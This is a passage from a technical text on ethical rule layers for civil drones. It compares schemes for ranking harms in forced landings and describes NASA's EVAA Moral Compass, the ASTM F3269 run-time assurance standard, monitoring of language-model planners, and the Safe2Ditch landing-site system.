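When Dennis and Fisher restated the case in 2024, they replaced the detailed rules with the four broad principles and added an empty field as an option. Landing there breaks no principle, so it ranks first. Landing in the power-line field and landing on the road are both labelled only as damage to property, so if the empty field is unavailable, the ranking can no longer choose between them. Broad principles may therefore fail to separate two quite different landings, although detailed rules may count the same harm twice.

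Ranks are also hard to combine across contexts. The 2013 design assumes that an aircraft is in one known context at a time, but a delivery drone might be inside an airport's control zone and above a nature reserve at once. If the airport's policy gives rank 2 to entering a flight path and the reserve's policy gives rank 2 to disturbing nesting birds, the equal ranks don't mean that the harms are equally serious, because nobody has compared them. Dennis and colleagues recognise that an agent in this position cannot judge which plan is more ethical, and leave the problem to later work.

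### Four ways to choose among the same landing sites

In the low-fuel case, the choice of site depends on the ranking scheme. The table compares four schemes, first with all three sites available and then with traffic blocking the road. The probabilities used in the last row are invented and are explained below.

| Scheme | Choice from all three sites | Choice without the road |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition on endangering people | Road or power-line field, with no way to choose | Power-line field |
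| Strict ranking | Road | Power-line field |
| Weighted sum, with the ranks as weights | Road | Field with people |
| Least expected harm | Field with people | Field with people |

An absolute prohibition is the easiest scheme to explain and test, and it works well while at least one permitted option remains. But if every rule in the low-fuel case were absolute, all three landings would be forbidden, because each breaks the 500-foot rule. The table assumes a ban only on endangering people, which leaves two sites and no reason to prefer either.

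A weighted sum gives each breach a number and adds the numbers up. The simplest numbers to use are the existing ranks. The road scores 4 + 2 = 6, the field with people 5 + 2 = 7 and the power-line field 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The drone chooses the option with the lowest score, so it picks the road, as it does under Ethan's method. If the road is unavailable, however, the drone lands among people, because several lesser breaches add up to more than one serious one.

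Steeper weights would prevent this. Doubling the weight at each rank gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The road then scores 10, the power-line field 15 and the field with people 18, which is Ethan's order. A weighted sum matches a strict ranking when each weight exceeds the total weight of all the lesser breaches that one plan could involve. Doubling is not enough if two rules share a rank, as they do in the intruder scenario, because breaking both rank 2 rules would score 4, the same as breaking the rank 3 rule.

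Weights can also account for degree. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that simulate each possible action and measure how close it would bring people to danger, the robot to danger, and the robot to its goal. The robots use a weighted sum of these measures to choose an action. Unlike Ethan, they can therefore distinguish a near miss from a collision.

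Using weights requires someone to decide how bad each harm is relative to the others. If injuring a person has a weight of 1,000 and damaging a roof has a weight of 1, the designer has decided that 1,001 damaged roofs are worse than an injury. Many people would refuse to endorse any such number. A strict ranking avoids the need for one, but it still involves a less visible judgement about relative harm, because it gives injury infinite weight compared with property damage. No amount of property damage could then justify even the smallest risk to a person.

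GenEth, another system in the 2018 survey, learns from ethicists' judgements of individual cases. It scores each of two actions on several duties, takes the difference for each duty, and learns which combinations of differences favour which action. In a study with a care robot, it divided the possible cases into 13 regions. People often find it easier to judge a case than to say how much weight each duty should have. The boundaries between the regions still imply trade-offs between duties, though, and a designer would have to examine the boundaries to identify those trade-offs.

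Choosing by least expected harm means multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability, adding the results for each option and taking the option with the lowest total. Suppose landing on the road has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring somebody, because a car may come round the bend. The chance is 1 in 1,000 in the power-line field, and 1 in 10,000 in the field with people, who are all at the far end. If each accident would injure one person, the expected serious injuries are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The field with people is the safest by a factor of ten, although Ethan ranks it last.

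With these numbers, the calculation seems right and the ranking wrong. But the numbers are invented, and a drone with a failing engine may have little basis for estimating real ones. If the people start running towards the aircraft, the risk could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 during the landing. (A later section explains how engineers estimate casualties for real landing sites.) The calculation also counts only deaths and serious injuries. To include the power cut caused by severing a line, the designer again has to decide how heavily to weigh it against casualties.

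Some philosophers combine the schemes. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, a 2019 paper, describes a version of duty-based ethics in which an agent should maximise expected utility, but only among the actions that its other principles allow. In the low-fuel case, a ban on landing in a field with people would leave the road and the power-line field, and the estimates above would favour the power-line field. Each of the three sites is therefore the right choice under some reputable scheme. The combined scheme gives no answer when the ban removes every site, so it needs a ranking as a fallback.

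The opposite combination keeps Ethan's order of priorities but replaces its yes-or-no labels with probabilities. Almost any landing has some chance of hurting somebody, so the risk to people would decide nearly every choice. A one-in-a-billion difference in that risk could outweigh the loss of a hospital's power supply. Ignoring small differences in risk would avoid this, but it can make the ranking circular, with option A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

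Suppose that sites A, B and C have expected casualties of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 per 10,000 landings, and that the drone ignores differences smaller than 1.0. Property damage is greatest at A and least at C. B ranks above A, and C above B, because the risks in each pair count as equal and the higher-ranked site has less damage. But A ranks above C, because its expected casualties are lower by 1.6. The chosen site therefore depends on which pair the software compares first.

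Fixed bands prevent the circular ranking. If everything below 2.0 counts as low risk, A and B are both in the low band and B wins. The drawback is that 1.99 and 2.01 fall into different bands, although no sensor could tell them apart. Even so, this is probably the most workable design for a civil drone. Its ordered bands put people before property, it uses the estimates where they exist, and a regulator can read and argue about the boundaries.

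### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic can soften such edges. It lets a landing site be crowded to a degree between 0 and 1, rather than simply crowded or not. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes how a fuzzy ethical system grades each action on several ethical dimensions, applies if-then rules to the grades, turns the result into a single score and selects an action by its score.

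Smith's master's thesis, *Design of Ethical Autonomous Agents for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Fuzzy Logic* (2022), applies the idea to an emergency landing. It follows utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Smith wrote the rules with Matlab's fuzzy-logic tools and connected the resulting system to a flight simulator. The system also draws a graphic to show the user why it made its choice, which helps because a fuzzy score alone is hard to interpret.

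In an invented example, four people are near a landing site, and the designer has decided that four counts as "few" to degree 0.6 and "many" to degree 0.4. One rule rates harm to few people as moderate (0.5), and another rates harm to many as severe (0.9). A simple weighted average gives a score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. With a fifth person, the degrees might become 0.4 and 0.6, which would raise the score to 0.74, whereas Ethan would treat the two sites as identical.

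"Many to degree 0.4" describes how well the word "many" fits four people, not the probability of hitting one of them. The example also represents utilitarianism poorly for large crowds, because once a crowd is fully "many", its score stays at 0.9 whether it contains 50 people or 500. A designer can add more categories, but the values 0.5 and 0.9 are still judgments about how much each outcome should count, even though they look like descriptions.

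Two related designs first use fuzzy logic to estimate risk. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a module that calculates a level of ethical risk and a further set of rules that turns that level into behaviour. The design is meant to accommodate any ethical theory that a team can express as rules. *A fuzzy based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft* covers airliners that have lost all thrust, and ranks the sites within gliding distance by the risk of each site and the route to it. Experienced airline pilots helped to define the categories and rules. The crew receives the ranking and makes the decision, so it can catch a strange result, but a drone without a link has no crew to do this.

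*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) adapts the method to SLEEC rules. It describes earlier fuzzy work on ethics as conceptual, descriptive or limited to risk assessment. Smith's simulator demonstration is at least a partial exception, though it is far from an operational system.

### The drone dilemma

The schemes so far differ mainly in how they combine harms, but ethical theories also differ on what should count. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote formal versions of three theories and applied them to the same military thought experiment. A drone is flying to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied munitions factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, saving the civilians but losing itself and leaving the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher,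 in which case the missile harms the civilians.

Their utilitarian model compares the good and bad results of the two decisions. It cannot produce a result without a way to compare people and goods. Once the designers place people above goods, the model classifies shielding the civilians as acceptable and the attack as unacceptable.

The duty-based model classifies each decision as good, neutral or bad in itself, regardless of its consequences. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that both decisions are good, so the model permits both and does not help the drone choose.

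Their third model uses the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology about actions with both good and bad results. It accepts a decision only if the decision is not bad in itself, no bad result is the means to a good one, and the bad results are proportionate to the good ones. Shielding the civilians fails the second requirement, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving them. The attack meets the first two requirements, and whether it meets the third depends on how the model combines several results.

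| Decision | Utilitarian, with people above goods | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the civilians | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Attack the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how results are combined |

The entry is uncertain because the proportionality test can be written in two ways, and few people outside the design team would notice which one was chosen. One version requires every bad result to be proportionate to at least one good result. The attack passes this version, because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory. The other version requires every good result to have at least one bad result proportionate to it. The attack fails this version, because harming civilians is out of proportion to keeping the drone undamaged.

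Subjective choices also enter much earlier, when someone decides which facts to include and which of them are good. In this model the facts are certain and each has only two values, so the drone either reaches its goal or does not. Bonnemains and colleagues note that a third value, for a goal the drone can never reach, would be more realistic. They also acknowledge that their priority for people over goods ignores magnitude, so a slight injury would outweigh the loss of a factory. Yet their double-effect model treats harm to people as proportionate to saving that factory. The same design team made both assumptions about the same case, although the assumptions belong to different theories.

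The ban on using a bad result as a means also causes trouble outside the battlefield. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program from their own research that used a similar rule. The program should have evacuated a house during a fire at night, which required turning on the lights so that people could see their way out. The designers had given the lights a value of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. Because the lights had a negative value and were a means to safety, the rule prevented the program from evacuating the house. The team could not agree on a satisfactory fix, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on.

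A civil drone could have the same fault. If the designer of a show drone counts the loss of the aircraft as the means of protecting the spectators, the double-effect rule would forbid the geofence cut-off. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

They conclude that one theory is not enough, and mention voting among theories as a possible line of research. A simple vote would not settle the drone dilemma, because the result depends on which proportionality test is used. Two of the three models accept shielding the civilians. Under the more lenient test, two also accept the attack, so the vote is tied. Under the stricter test, only one accepts the attack, so shielding the civilians wins. Before deployment, a design team could still run the three models on a collection of emergencies and take each disagreement to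 the people with authority over the rules.

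## Connecting the rule layer to the flight controls

A ranked policy has no effect until software applies it to manoeuvres the drone can fly and sends the result to the autopilot. A designer can put that software in four places, and its location determines which mistakes it can catch.

| Place | Inputs | Output | Can prevent | Cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan selector | Goal, context, plans labelled with possible breaches | One plan | Choosing a plan whose label shows a worse breach | Harms missing from the labels |
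| Filter that simulates each action | Candidate actions, a model of the drone and its surroundings | The permitted actions | Actions with a predicted harm | Harms outside the model |
| Switch above the autopilot | Sensor data, safety limits | Which software has control | Crossing a limit, whatever caused it | Hazards that have no monitor |
| Path planner | Destination, map, limits and costs | A route | Flying into places with no good way out | Sudden faults between one plan and the next |

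Ethan works in the plan selector, so it depends entirely on the planner's labels. A filter can predict the harms instead. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes such a filter, the "consequence engine" that Alan Winfield and his colleagues built for small wheeled robots. The engine simulates every available action and scores the result separately for the robot and for any person nearby, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the engine permits the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it permits only the actions with the lowest score for the person.

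Suppose a person is walking towards the hole. If the robot carries on to its goal, the outcome for the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, they may collide, which scores 4. The engine therefore permits only the second action, even though the robot normally has to avoid collisions.

In the experiments, other robots played the people. With one "person" in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. A correct ranking did not guarantee a rescue, because the result depended on noise, on which "person" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

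Dennis and colleagues then rewrote the engine as a separate component that puts people before the robot. It adds up the scores of everyone in the same group, so unlike Ethan, it takes account of how many are affected. It also treats two collisions (4 + 4 = 8) as less serious than one fall (10), a trade-off that is easy to overlook. A drone would need a much richer model that includes wind, remaining thrust and the movements of people below.

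In a path planner, a rule can be a limit or a penalty. A limit removes a school playground from the map, while a penalty allows routes across it but makes the planner less likely to choose them. If the penalty is 1 for each metre over open ground and 5 for each metre over houses, a direct route over 400 metres of houses has a total penalty of 2,000. The planner will prefer a detour of 1,500 metres over fields, but not one of 2,500 metres. Moore, Young and colleagues tested a related idea at NASA (*Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance*, 2024). Before take-off, their software assessed flight plans for wind, power consumption and risk to people below, and notified operators of hazardous segments so that they could change the route.

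A drone should probably use several of these places at once. The planner can keep it close to good landing sites, a selector or filter can compare the options after a fault, and the switch is a backup for cases they miss.

### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA put its rules in the switch that selects which controller flies the aircraft. Mark Skoog led the work at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, and the software became the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy* describes the original vision, in which an emergency call would launch a drone to an injured person in the wilderness. The drone would plan its own route, deliver medical supplies and connect the patient to medical staff.

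EVAA grew out of a system for F-16 fighters. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, that system locks the pilot out, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then hands control back. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots. EVAA extends the idea to several hazards, with a separate monitor for each. In an interview for Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog said that a single monitor for every hazard would become as difficult to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supervising. By then his team was using the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries.

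Two monitors may request opposite manoeuvres at once. Each one therefore uses a set of "rules of behavior" to score how serious the consequence will be if it does not get control. A component called the Moral Compass compares these scores and gives control to the monitor with the highest score. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks the priorities as people, then property, then the mission. In some circumstances the rules may allow the drone to be destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft.

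The architecture lets a regulator, or whoever else has authority over an area, change the weights by supplying a different set of rules. Graham Warwick, one of the interviewers, imagined a drone crossing open country in Oklahoma and loading the local authority's rules on noise and privacy as it entered the airspace over Tulsa. However, scores from two authorities, like ranks from two contexts, are comparable only if somebody has put them on the same scale.

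A delivery drone is flying in a valley, with a hill on its right, closed airspace on its left and a light aircraft approaching. The scores in this example are invented.

| Monitor | Consequence of being refused control | Score | Manoeuvre it requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Collision with an occupied aircraft | 90 | Turn right |
| Terrain | Loss of the drone on an empty hillside | 60 | Turn left |
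| Airspace | Entry into closed airspace | 20 | Turn right |

The traffic monitor has the highest score, so the drone turns right, away from the aircraft and towards the hill. If the hill comes too close before the aircraft has passed, the traffic monitor still has the higher score and the drone crashes. The rules permit this because the drone has protected the people in the aircraft, but the crash may have been unnecessary. For example, a left turn might also have avoided the aircraft, although it would have taken the drone into the closed airspace. The drone acts on the most urgent monitor without comparing manoeuvres, so it can miss a better one.

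The second version of EVAA seems to address this. A diagram by Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, shows the monitors passing on "non-viable maneuvers by consequence". This probably means that each monitor also identifies the manoeuvres that would cause its own hazard and gives each one a score. In the valley, flying straight on would then carry a penalty of 90, turning right 60 and turning left 20, so the drone would turn left and enter the closed airspace.

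Without that exchange, the drone could behave worse if there were hikers on the hillside. The terrain monitor might then score 95, and the right turn would bring the drone close enough for that monitor to take control and turn left, back towards the aircraft. Once the drone is clear of the hill, the terrain monitor releases control, the traffic monitor turns the drone right again, and the cycle repeats. Even with the exchange, the Moral Compass uses only the highest-scored consequence and does not add scores together, so it rates a manoeuvre that causes two hazards scored at 60 no worse than a manoeuvre that causes one.

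### What NASA flew, and what followed

Flight tests of the first version began in May 2017. Skoog's slides include a flight near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, in which control passed between the waypoint-following software, the geofence monitor and the ground-collision monitor. Skoog presents this as the resolution of a conflict between monitors, but does not report how many conflicts the team tried or how often the outcome was right. The flight shows that the switch can work in the air, but gives little indication of its reliability.

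For the second version, NASA worked with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US Department of Defense. The test aircraft was to be the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. The team planned four software builds. In the first, EVAA only read the sensors. In the second, an operator threw a switch to start a recovery manoeuvre. The third added automatic avoidance of terrain and aircraft, and the fourth added more monitors and a forced-landing system.

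The pandemic stopped flying just as the team was preparing to test the second build. The developers worked from home, connecting the EVAA flight hardware to a simulator. The software lead flew a demonstration with a joystick, and EVAA interrupted him when it detected a hazard. In May 2021, Aviation Week reported that flight tests were still expected later that year. NASA later wrote that the pandemic kept the team from completing them.

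According to that summary, the software avoided mid-air collisions in simulation at a rate far above the standards then being considered for small drones. The forced-landing system did as well as or better than human pilots in rural and wilderness areas. The summary gives no figures, and these results concern individual safety functions, so they do not show whether the Moral Compass chose well between them.

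NASA's technology transfer office now manages the software. Warwick reported in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA had delivered a version to several other agencies. In a student project, *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface*, Mikaelian, Samoy and Carrillo (2022) worked on displays to show an operator which manoeuvres the aircraft could still make.

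Flight tests of the approach resumed through a private company, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which Skoog now leads. Since 2024 the company has been developing a system with several monitors for the US defence company Shield AI. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three sets of flights. In June 2025 a Cessna carried a ground-collision monitor that issued "pull up" alerts. In August the monitor stopped a remotely controlled aircraft from following its own planner into simulated terrain. In November a light aircraft, caught between traffic on its right and terrain, turned left and climbed.

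The November flight closely resembles the valley example. However, Logan is a Shield AI engineer writing on the company's website, and he gives no failure rates. He also does not mention the Moral Compass or replaceable rules of behavior. These flights provide evidence about collision avoidance with more than one monitor, but not about choosing whom or what to protect.

### Run-time assurance and ASTM F3269

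EVAA is a form of run-time assurance, in which simple, trusted software watches complex software and takes control when a safety limit is close. According to Ancel (2022), the monitor must be independent of the software it watches, simpler than that software and less likely to fail. The complex software is often a commercial autopilot whose maker has not produced the evidence that aviation authorities normally require.

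The industry standard is ASTM International's F3269, first published in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The latest edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has a broader title because the method can also suit aircraft with pilots.

In the standard's design, an input manager checks the sensor data for consistency. A safety monitor then compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or of the complex software, with limits the designer has set. If the drone is about to cross a limit, the monitor triggers a switch that disconnects the complex software and connects a recovery function, such as a climb or a landing. The switch passes on commands from only one source at a time.

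In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the 2021 revision of the standard, which they helped to write. One important idea is coverage, which means that every condition in which the complex software will operate must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid flight in that condition.

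This test shows where ethical rules are needed. A drone with a dead motor over a crowded market may have no recovery that is safe for everyone. Coverage would require the designer to keep the drone away from the market. The rule layer handles the remaining cases, such as a crowd that has gathered somewhere the map shows as empty.

The standard also affects how complicated the rule layer can be. The monitor, switch and recovery functions need the same level of assurance as the job the complex software performs. ASTM lists fuzzy logic and probabilistic algorithms among the features that make software hard to assure by ordinary means. A fuzzy rule layer like Smith's, from the previous section, would probably count as complex software and need its own monitor, while a short ranked list of rules has a better chance of being a trusted part.

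The revised F3269 requires the safety monitor to give the switch one unambiguous choice, based on a clear order of priority, but lets the designer set that order. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the standard even if its ethical priorities are bad. Nagarajan and colleagues call for further research on how to choose between monitors.

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown small drones with this type of protection. Moore and colleagues describe two series of flights. In the first, the software recorded the manoeuvres it would have made without carrying them out. In the second, its commands directed the aircraft. The onboard risk assessment combined data on the battery, motors, navigation, communications, population density and danger of losing control. Ancel (2024) describes the same progression. A rule layer could be tested in the same order, because recording its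 choices first would let a team find bad ones before they can hurt anyone.

Commercial systems already use the same connection to the autopilot for the narrower task of avoiding other aircraft. AAM International's *Vigilant Aerospace Advances Autonomous Airspace Safety with Onboard Detect-and-Avoid Flight Milestones* (2026) describes a single-board computer that tracks nearby aircraft, calculates avoidance manoeuvres with FAA algorithms and sends them directly to the autopilot.

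### One decision cycle

Suppose a six-rotor delivery drone loses a motor while crossing a riverside park at 45 knots (about 23 metres per second). The figures for this drone are illustrative.

The software first collects sensor data and checks the age of each reading. The position is 0.1 seconds old, but the camera software takes 0.4 seconds to detect people. The drone travels about nine metres in that time, almost all of the ten-metre safety distance in the landing rule from an earlier section. The software has to correct for this movement or use a wider margin.

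Next it lists the candidate actions: land on the lawn below, ditch in the river, continue to a prepared landing pad 600 metres away, hover or fly home. The list should include the drone's ordinary failsafes, because otherwise the rule layer may choose something worse than the failsafe it was meant to improve on.

The software then removes the options that the damaged aircraft cannot carry out. NASA's team planned to test EVAA's avoidance manoeuvres individually and use the results to predict how much space each would need. A prediction based on an intact aircraft is too optimistic for one that has lost a motor. If the drone can no longer hold its height, the software removes hovering, flying home and reaching the pad. This check has to come before the ethical comparison. Otherwise the rules may rank the pad highest because it is empty, and the drone will come down on a road along the way.

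Two landing options are left, the lawn and the river. People are within ten metres of the landing point on the lawn and nobody is in the river, so the rule check selects the river.

The autopilot cannot act on an instruction like "ditch in the river". Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes a component of EVAA, called a command coupler, that translates each request into values the autopilot can follow. For the river ditching, these would be a heading, a descent rate and a target point. The software should then confirm that the drone is turning, because a weakened aircraft may not respond as expected.

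Finally, it logs the time, the age of each reading, every candidate action, the reason for each rejection, the rule version, the command and the aircraft's response. If the log contained only "ditch in river", an investigator could not tell whether the software had evaluated the lawn.

All of this has to fit into the time available. ASTM's first edition divides that time into four delays: processing the sensor data, deciding, starting the recovery and completing it. If *v* is the speed towards the hazard and *b* a safety buffer, the software must act no later than this distance from it:

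*d* = *v* × (*t*_input + *t*_decision + *t*_start + *t*_recovery) + *b*

A small-drone test in Skoog's slides gives realistic values for two of these terms, a speed of 45 knots and a buffer of 100 feet (about 30 metres). At that speed, a drone flying straight at the hazard would cross the buffer in 1.3 seconds. The GSSI Robotics rule check from an earlier section took about 40 milliseconds, or 3% of that time. If the sensor data takes 0.4 seconds, the drone needs 0.2 seconds to respond and the manoeuvre lasts 1.5 seconds, the four delays total 2.14 seconds. The drone would travel about 50 metres in that time, so to stay outside the buffer, the software must act about 80 metres from the hazard.

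In this example the rule check takes far less time than the sensing and the manoeuvre. A consequence engine might be slower. Simulating 20 actions at 50 milliseconds each would take one second, during which the drone would fly another 23 metres. The designer can simulate fewer actions, but may then leave out the best one.

### When the layer fails, and who can overrule it

If the rule layer crashes, the autopilot has to detect it quickly. The rule layer therefore usually sends the autopilot a short "alive" message several times a second. If the messages stop for, say, 0.3 seconds, the autopilot starts a stored failsafe. While the rule layer is working, it can keep that failsafe up to date, for example by storing "land at once" when the drone is over an empty field and "fly to the river" when it is over a market. The stored response needs an expiry time, since the river may be out of reach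 a minute later.

A command that reaches the autopilot late can be more dangerous than no command at all. The drone in the park flies 46 metres in two seconds, so a command to land straight down that arrives two seconds late may put it among people who were not near the original landing point. Every command should therefore have a time limit, and the autopilot should reject it once the limit has passed.

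When the rule layer finds no permitted action, it should fall back on the ranked policy and record that it did so, rather than treat the result as a software failure. It must also treat some actions as final. ASTM's first edition distinguishes temporary recoveries, after which the complex software regains control, from terminal ones, which last until the flight ends. For example, a drone should not restart its delivery halfway through a forced landing because a sensor briefly reports that the motor has recovered.

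Existing designs give the pilot different levels of authority. The F-16 system overrides the pilot for a few seconds. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot for light aircraft in which the pilot is the final backup and can disconnect the automation or take the controls. Aerospace America's *Aviation standards group to address automation centric design paradigm* lists who has authority in an emergency, once automation has replaced the pilot, among the field's unresolved questions. In a guide last updated in July 2026, ASTM acknowledges that the handover between automation and pilots can be hard to explain, particularly after a failure.

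For a civil drone, protection against losing control should probably have the highest priority, because a tumbling aircraft can't carry out any other instruction. Collision avoidance should come next, able to overrule the pilot for the few seconds it needs. For slower decisions, the pilot should outrank the rule layer, provided the link is working and the pilot's view is recent. If the layer predicts that the pilot's order will injure somebody, it should prompt the pilot to confirm the order when there is time.

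The rule layer should override the ordinary failsafes when it is working properly, and the failsafes should take over when it is not. A geofence cut-off over a cleared show area is a sensible exception, and a fault in the rule layer should not be able to block it.

### Language models as planners

A language model can turn "check the flooded houses on the east bank" into a flight plan, but nobody can predict its output well enough to certify it by ordinary means. F3269 treats such a model as complex software and lets it plan while trusted software limits what it can do. The agentic drones in Sapkota and colleagues' 2025 survey would need similar protection.

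Fixed rules cannot check free text, so the language model has to write its plan in a restricted format, such as a list of waypoints, heights and times. An ordinary program then checks the plan against airspace closures, the minimum height, the remaining energy and the ethical rules. It has to check the whole plan as well as each leg, because ten legs may each be acceptable but together leave too little battery to reach a landing site. If the plan fails, the program can return the reason and ask the model for another. There needs to be a limit on the number of attempts, after which a simpler planner takes over.

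The program that applies the rules needs a source of facts independent of the language model. If it accepts the model's description of a field as empty, it will apply the rules as if the field were empty, even if people are there. It should get the number of people from the sensors instead, and it should run where the language model cannot change the rules or their order.

The closest flight test to this design in 2025 was Shield AI's August trial, in which the company's Hivemind software planned a path into simulated terrain and the monitor intervened. Logan describes Hivemind as AI-enabled but does not call it a language model. The difference matters little for this type of monitor, because the monitor responds to where the aircraft is going, not how the planner chose the route. GSSI Robotics' firefighting code, which also works from sensor readings, could do a similar job. Neither example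 shows that fixed rules can catch a language model's subtler mistakes, such as searching the wrong street.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) reverses the roles by using a small language model as the checker for a simulated robot arm. The model takes a description of the task and estimates the probability that the action is unsafe. The software combines this estimate with measures of uncertainty and moves the arm to a safe pose if the result exceeds a threshold.

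The model classified about 73% of the test descriptions correctly, but it missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, almost a third. That miss rate would be far too high for the last check before a drone acts. The model also scores the wording of the task without sensing the scene, so "land on the lawn" would get the same score whether the lawn was empty or crowded. A drone with a dead motor also has no equivalent of the safe pose. A language model of this kind might still be useful as an early warning, followed by a check against fixed rules.

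### Faults and their traces in flight logs

Rapid switching occurs when two pieces of software keep taking control from each other, as in the valley with the hikers. In the log, the field showing which monitor has control alternates several times within a few seconds. The commanded heading swings left and right with each change, but the actual heading barely changes because the aircraft cannot turn fast enough to follow.

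Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers about this fault. A common remedy is to set two thresholds, so that the terrain monitor takes control 80 metres from the hill and releases it only at 120 metres. A minimum holding time also helps, but it can keep the drone in a manoeuvre that is no longer right. According to ASTM's first edition, repeated recoveries during one mission may be a sign that the complex software is faulty. The drone could, for example, abandon the mission and land after the third recovery.

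Stale data is harder to notice because every individual value may look normal. It appears as a reading that stays exactly the same while other sensors show the drone moving. If the position has not changed for two seconds at 23 metres per second, it is wrong by 46 metres. When the next reading arrives, the position jumps and the software may reverse its decision. F3269's input manager can check for such contradictions by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. The log must record when the sensor took each measurement, because delayed data will look fresh if the log records only when it reached the rule layer.

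Two failsafes can also conflict with each other without involving the rule layer. A low battery may trigger a landing while the geofence response commands the drone to climb and fly home, so the drone descends, climbs and descends again. The rule layer's log shows one steady command, while the autopilot's log shows mode changes that the rule layer never commanded. An investigator can see this only by comparing the two logs, which must use the same clock.

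ASTM's 2021 edition allows several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to control the same output. It is safest to send every request through one switch. On a drone with a purchased autopilot, this may mean turning off the built-in responses to low battery and geofence breaches, or setting their limits so that they act only after the rule layer has failed.

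## Choosing where to come down in a forced landing

To make a forced landing, a drone's software has to detect the fault, estimate how far the aircraft can still fly, list the sites in range, look for people on them, choose a site, commit to it and react if somebody walks onto it. NASA's Langley Research Center built a system called Safe2Ditch for this sequence and flew parts of it on small drones between 2015 and 2019.

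*Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) gives the system's order of priority as people on the ground, then property, then the drone itself. The software runs on an 85-gram onboard computer, so it works without a radio link. Its designers wanted an alternative to parachutes, whose weight reduces the payload.

### From the fault to a list of sites

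A finished Safe2Ditch would recognise a failed motor, an unexpected loss of battery power or a headwind too strong for the aircraft. With the prototype in 2018, the safety pilot started each emergency with a switch. Petty, Glaab and Glaab describe flights in 2019 in which a low battery could also trigger an emergency, in *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing*. These flights tested what happens after the alarm, and provide little evidence of whether the drone would raise it in time.

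The next step is to estimate how long the drone can stay in the air. In *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations*, Young, Ancel and colleagues tested a service that estimates the remaining charge and flying time and updates the charge estimate every second. They found the margin of error difficult to calculate, partly because the battery's voltage can vary with temperature.

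That margin matters because Safe2Ditch rejects a site only if the flight there would take longer than the estimated time left. Suppose the estimate is 60 seconds, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 seconds. A car park 35 seconds away and an empty field 50 seconds away both pass the test, but the drone has a 98% chance of reaching the car park and only an 80% chance of reaching the field. If the software takes 11 seconds to choose a site, the chance of reaching the field falls to about 47%.

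Safe2Ditch takes its candidate sites from a file the operator loads before the flight. The file lists each site's position, radius and likelihood of being clear of people. The software scores each site in range on distance, size and that likelihood, using weights the operator can change. If no site is in range, the drone starts descending where it is.

A prepared list of landing sites lets people, including local residents, check the sites before the flight. The weights used to choose among them need the same scrutiny, because a heavy weight on distance favours saving the aircraft and a heavy weight on clearance favours protecting the public. The prototype flew in a straight line to the chosen site without accounting for the people underneath, and its designers left that risk to a later version.

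### Looking for people, then committing

Safe2Ditch finds people by their movement. It compares successive camera images, picks out anything moving against the ground and converts its place in the image into a position on the map. If that position falls inside the landing site, the software looks for another site.

NASA tested this in 13 flights, using a remote-controlled car with a foam board on top in place of a person. In the six flights without the car, the software raised no false alarms. In the other seven, it detected the car within about two seconds but took much longer to change the drone's destination. The average delay was 11 seconds from a cruising height of 60 metres and 40 seconds from 120 metres. One flight raised the 120-metre average because the car spent a long time outside the site. At the drone's cruising speed of 10 metres per second, a 40-second delay uses up 400 metres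 of range.

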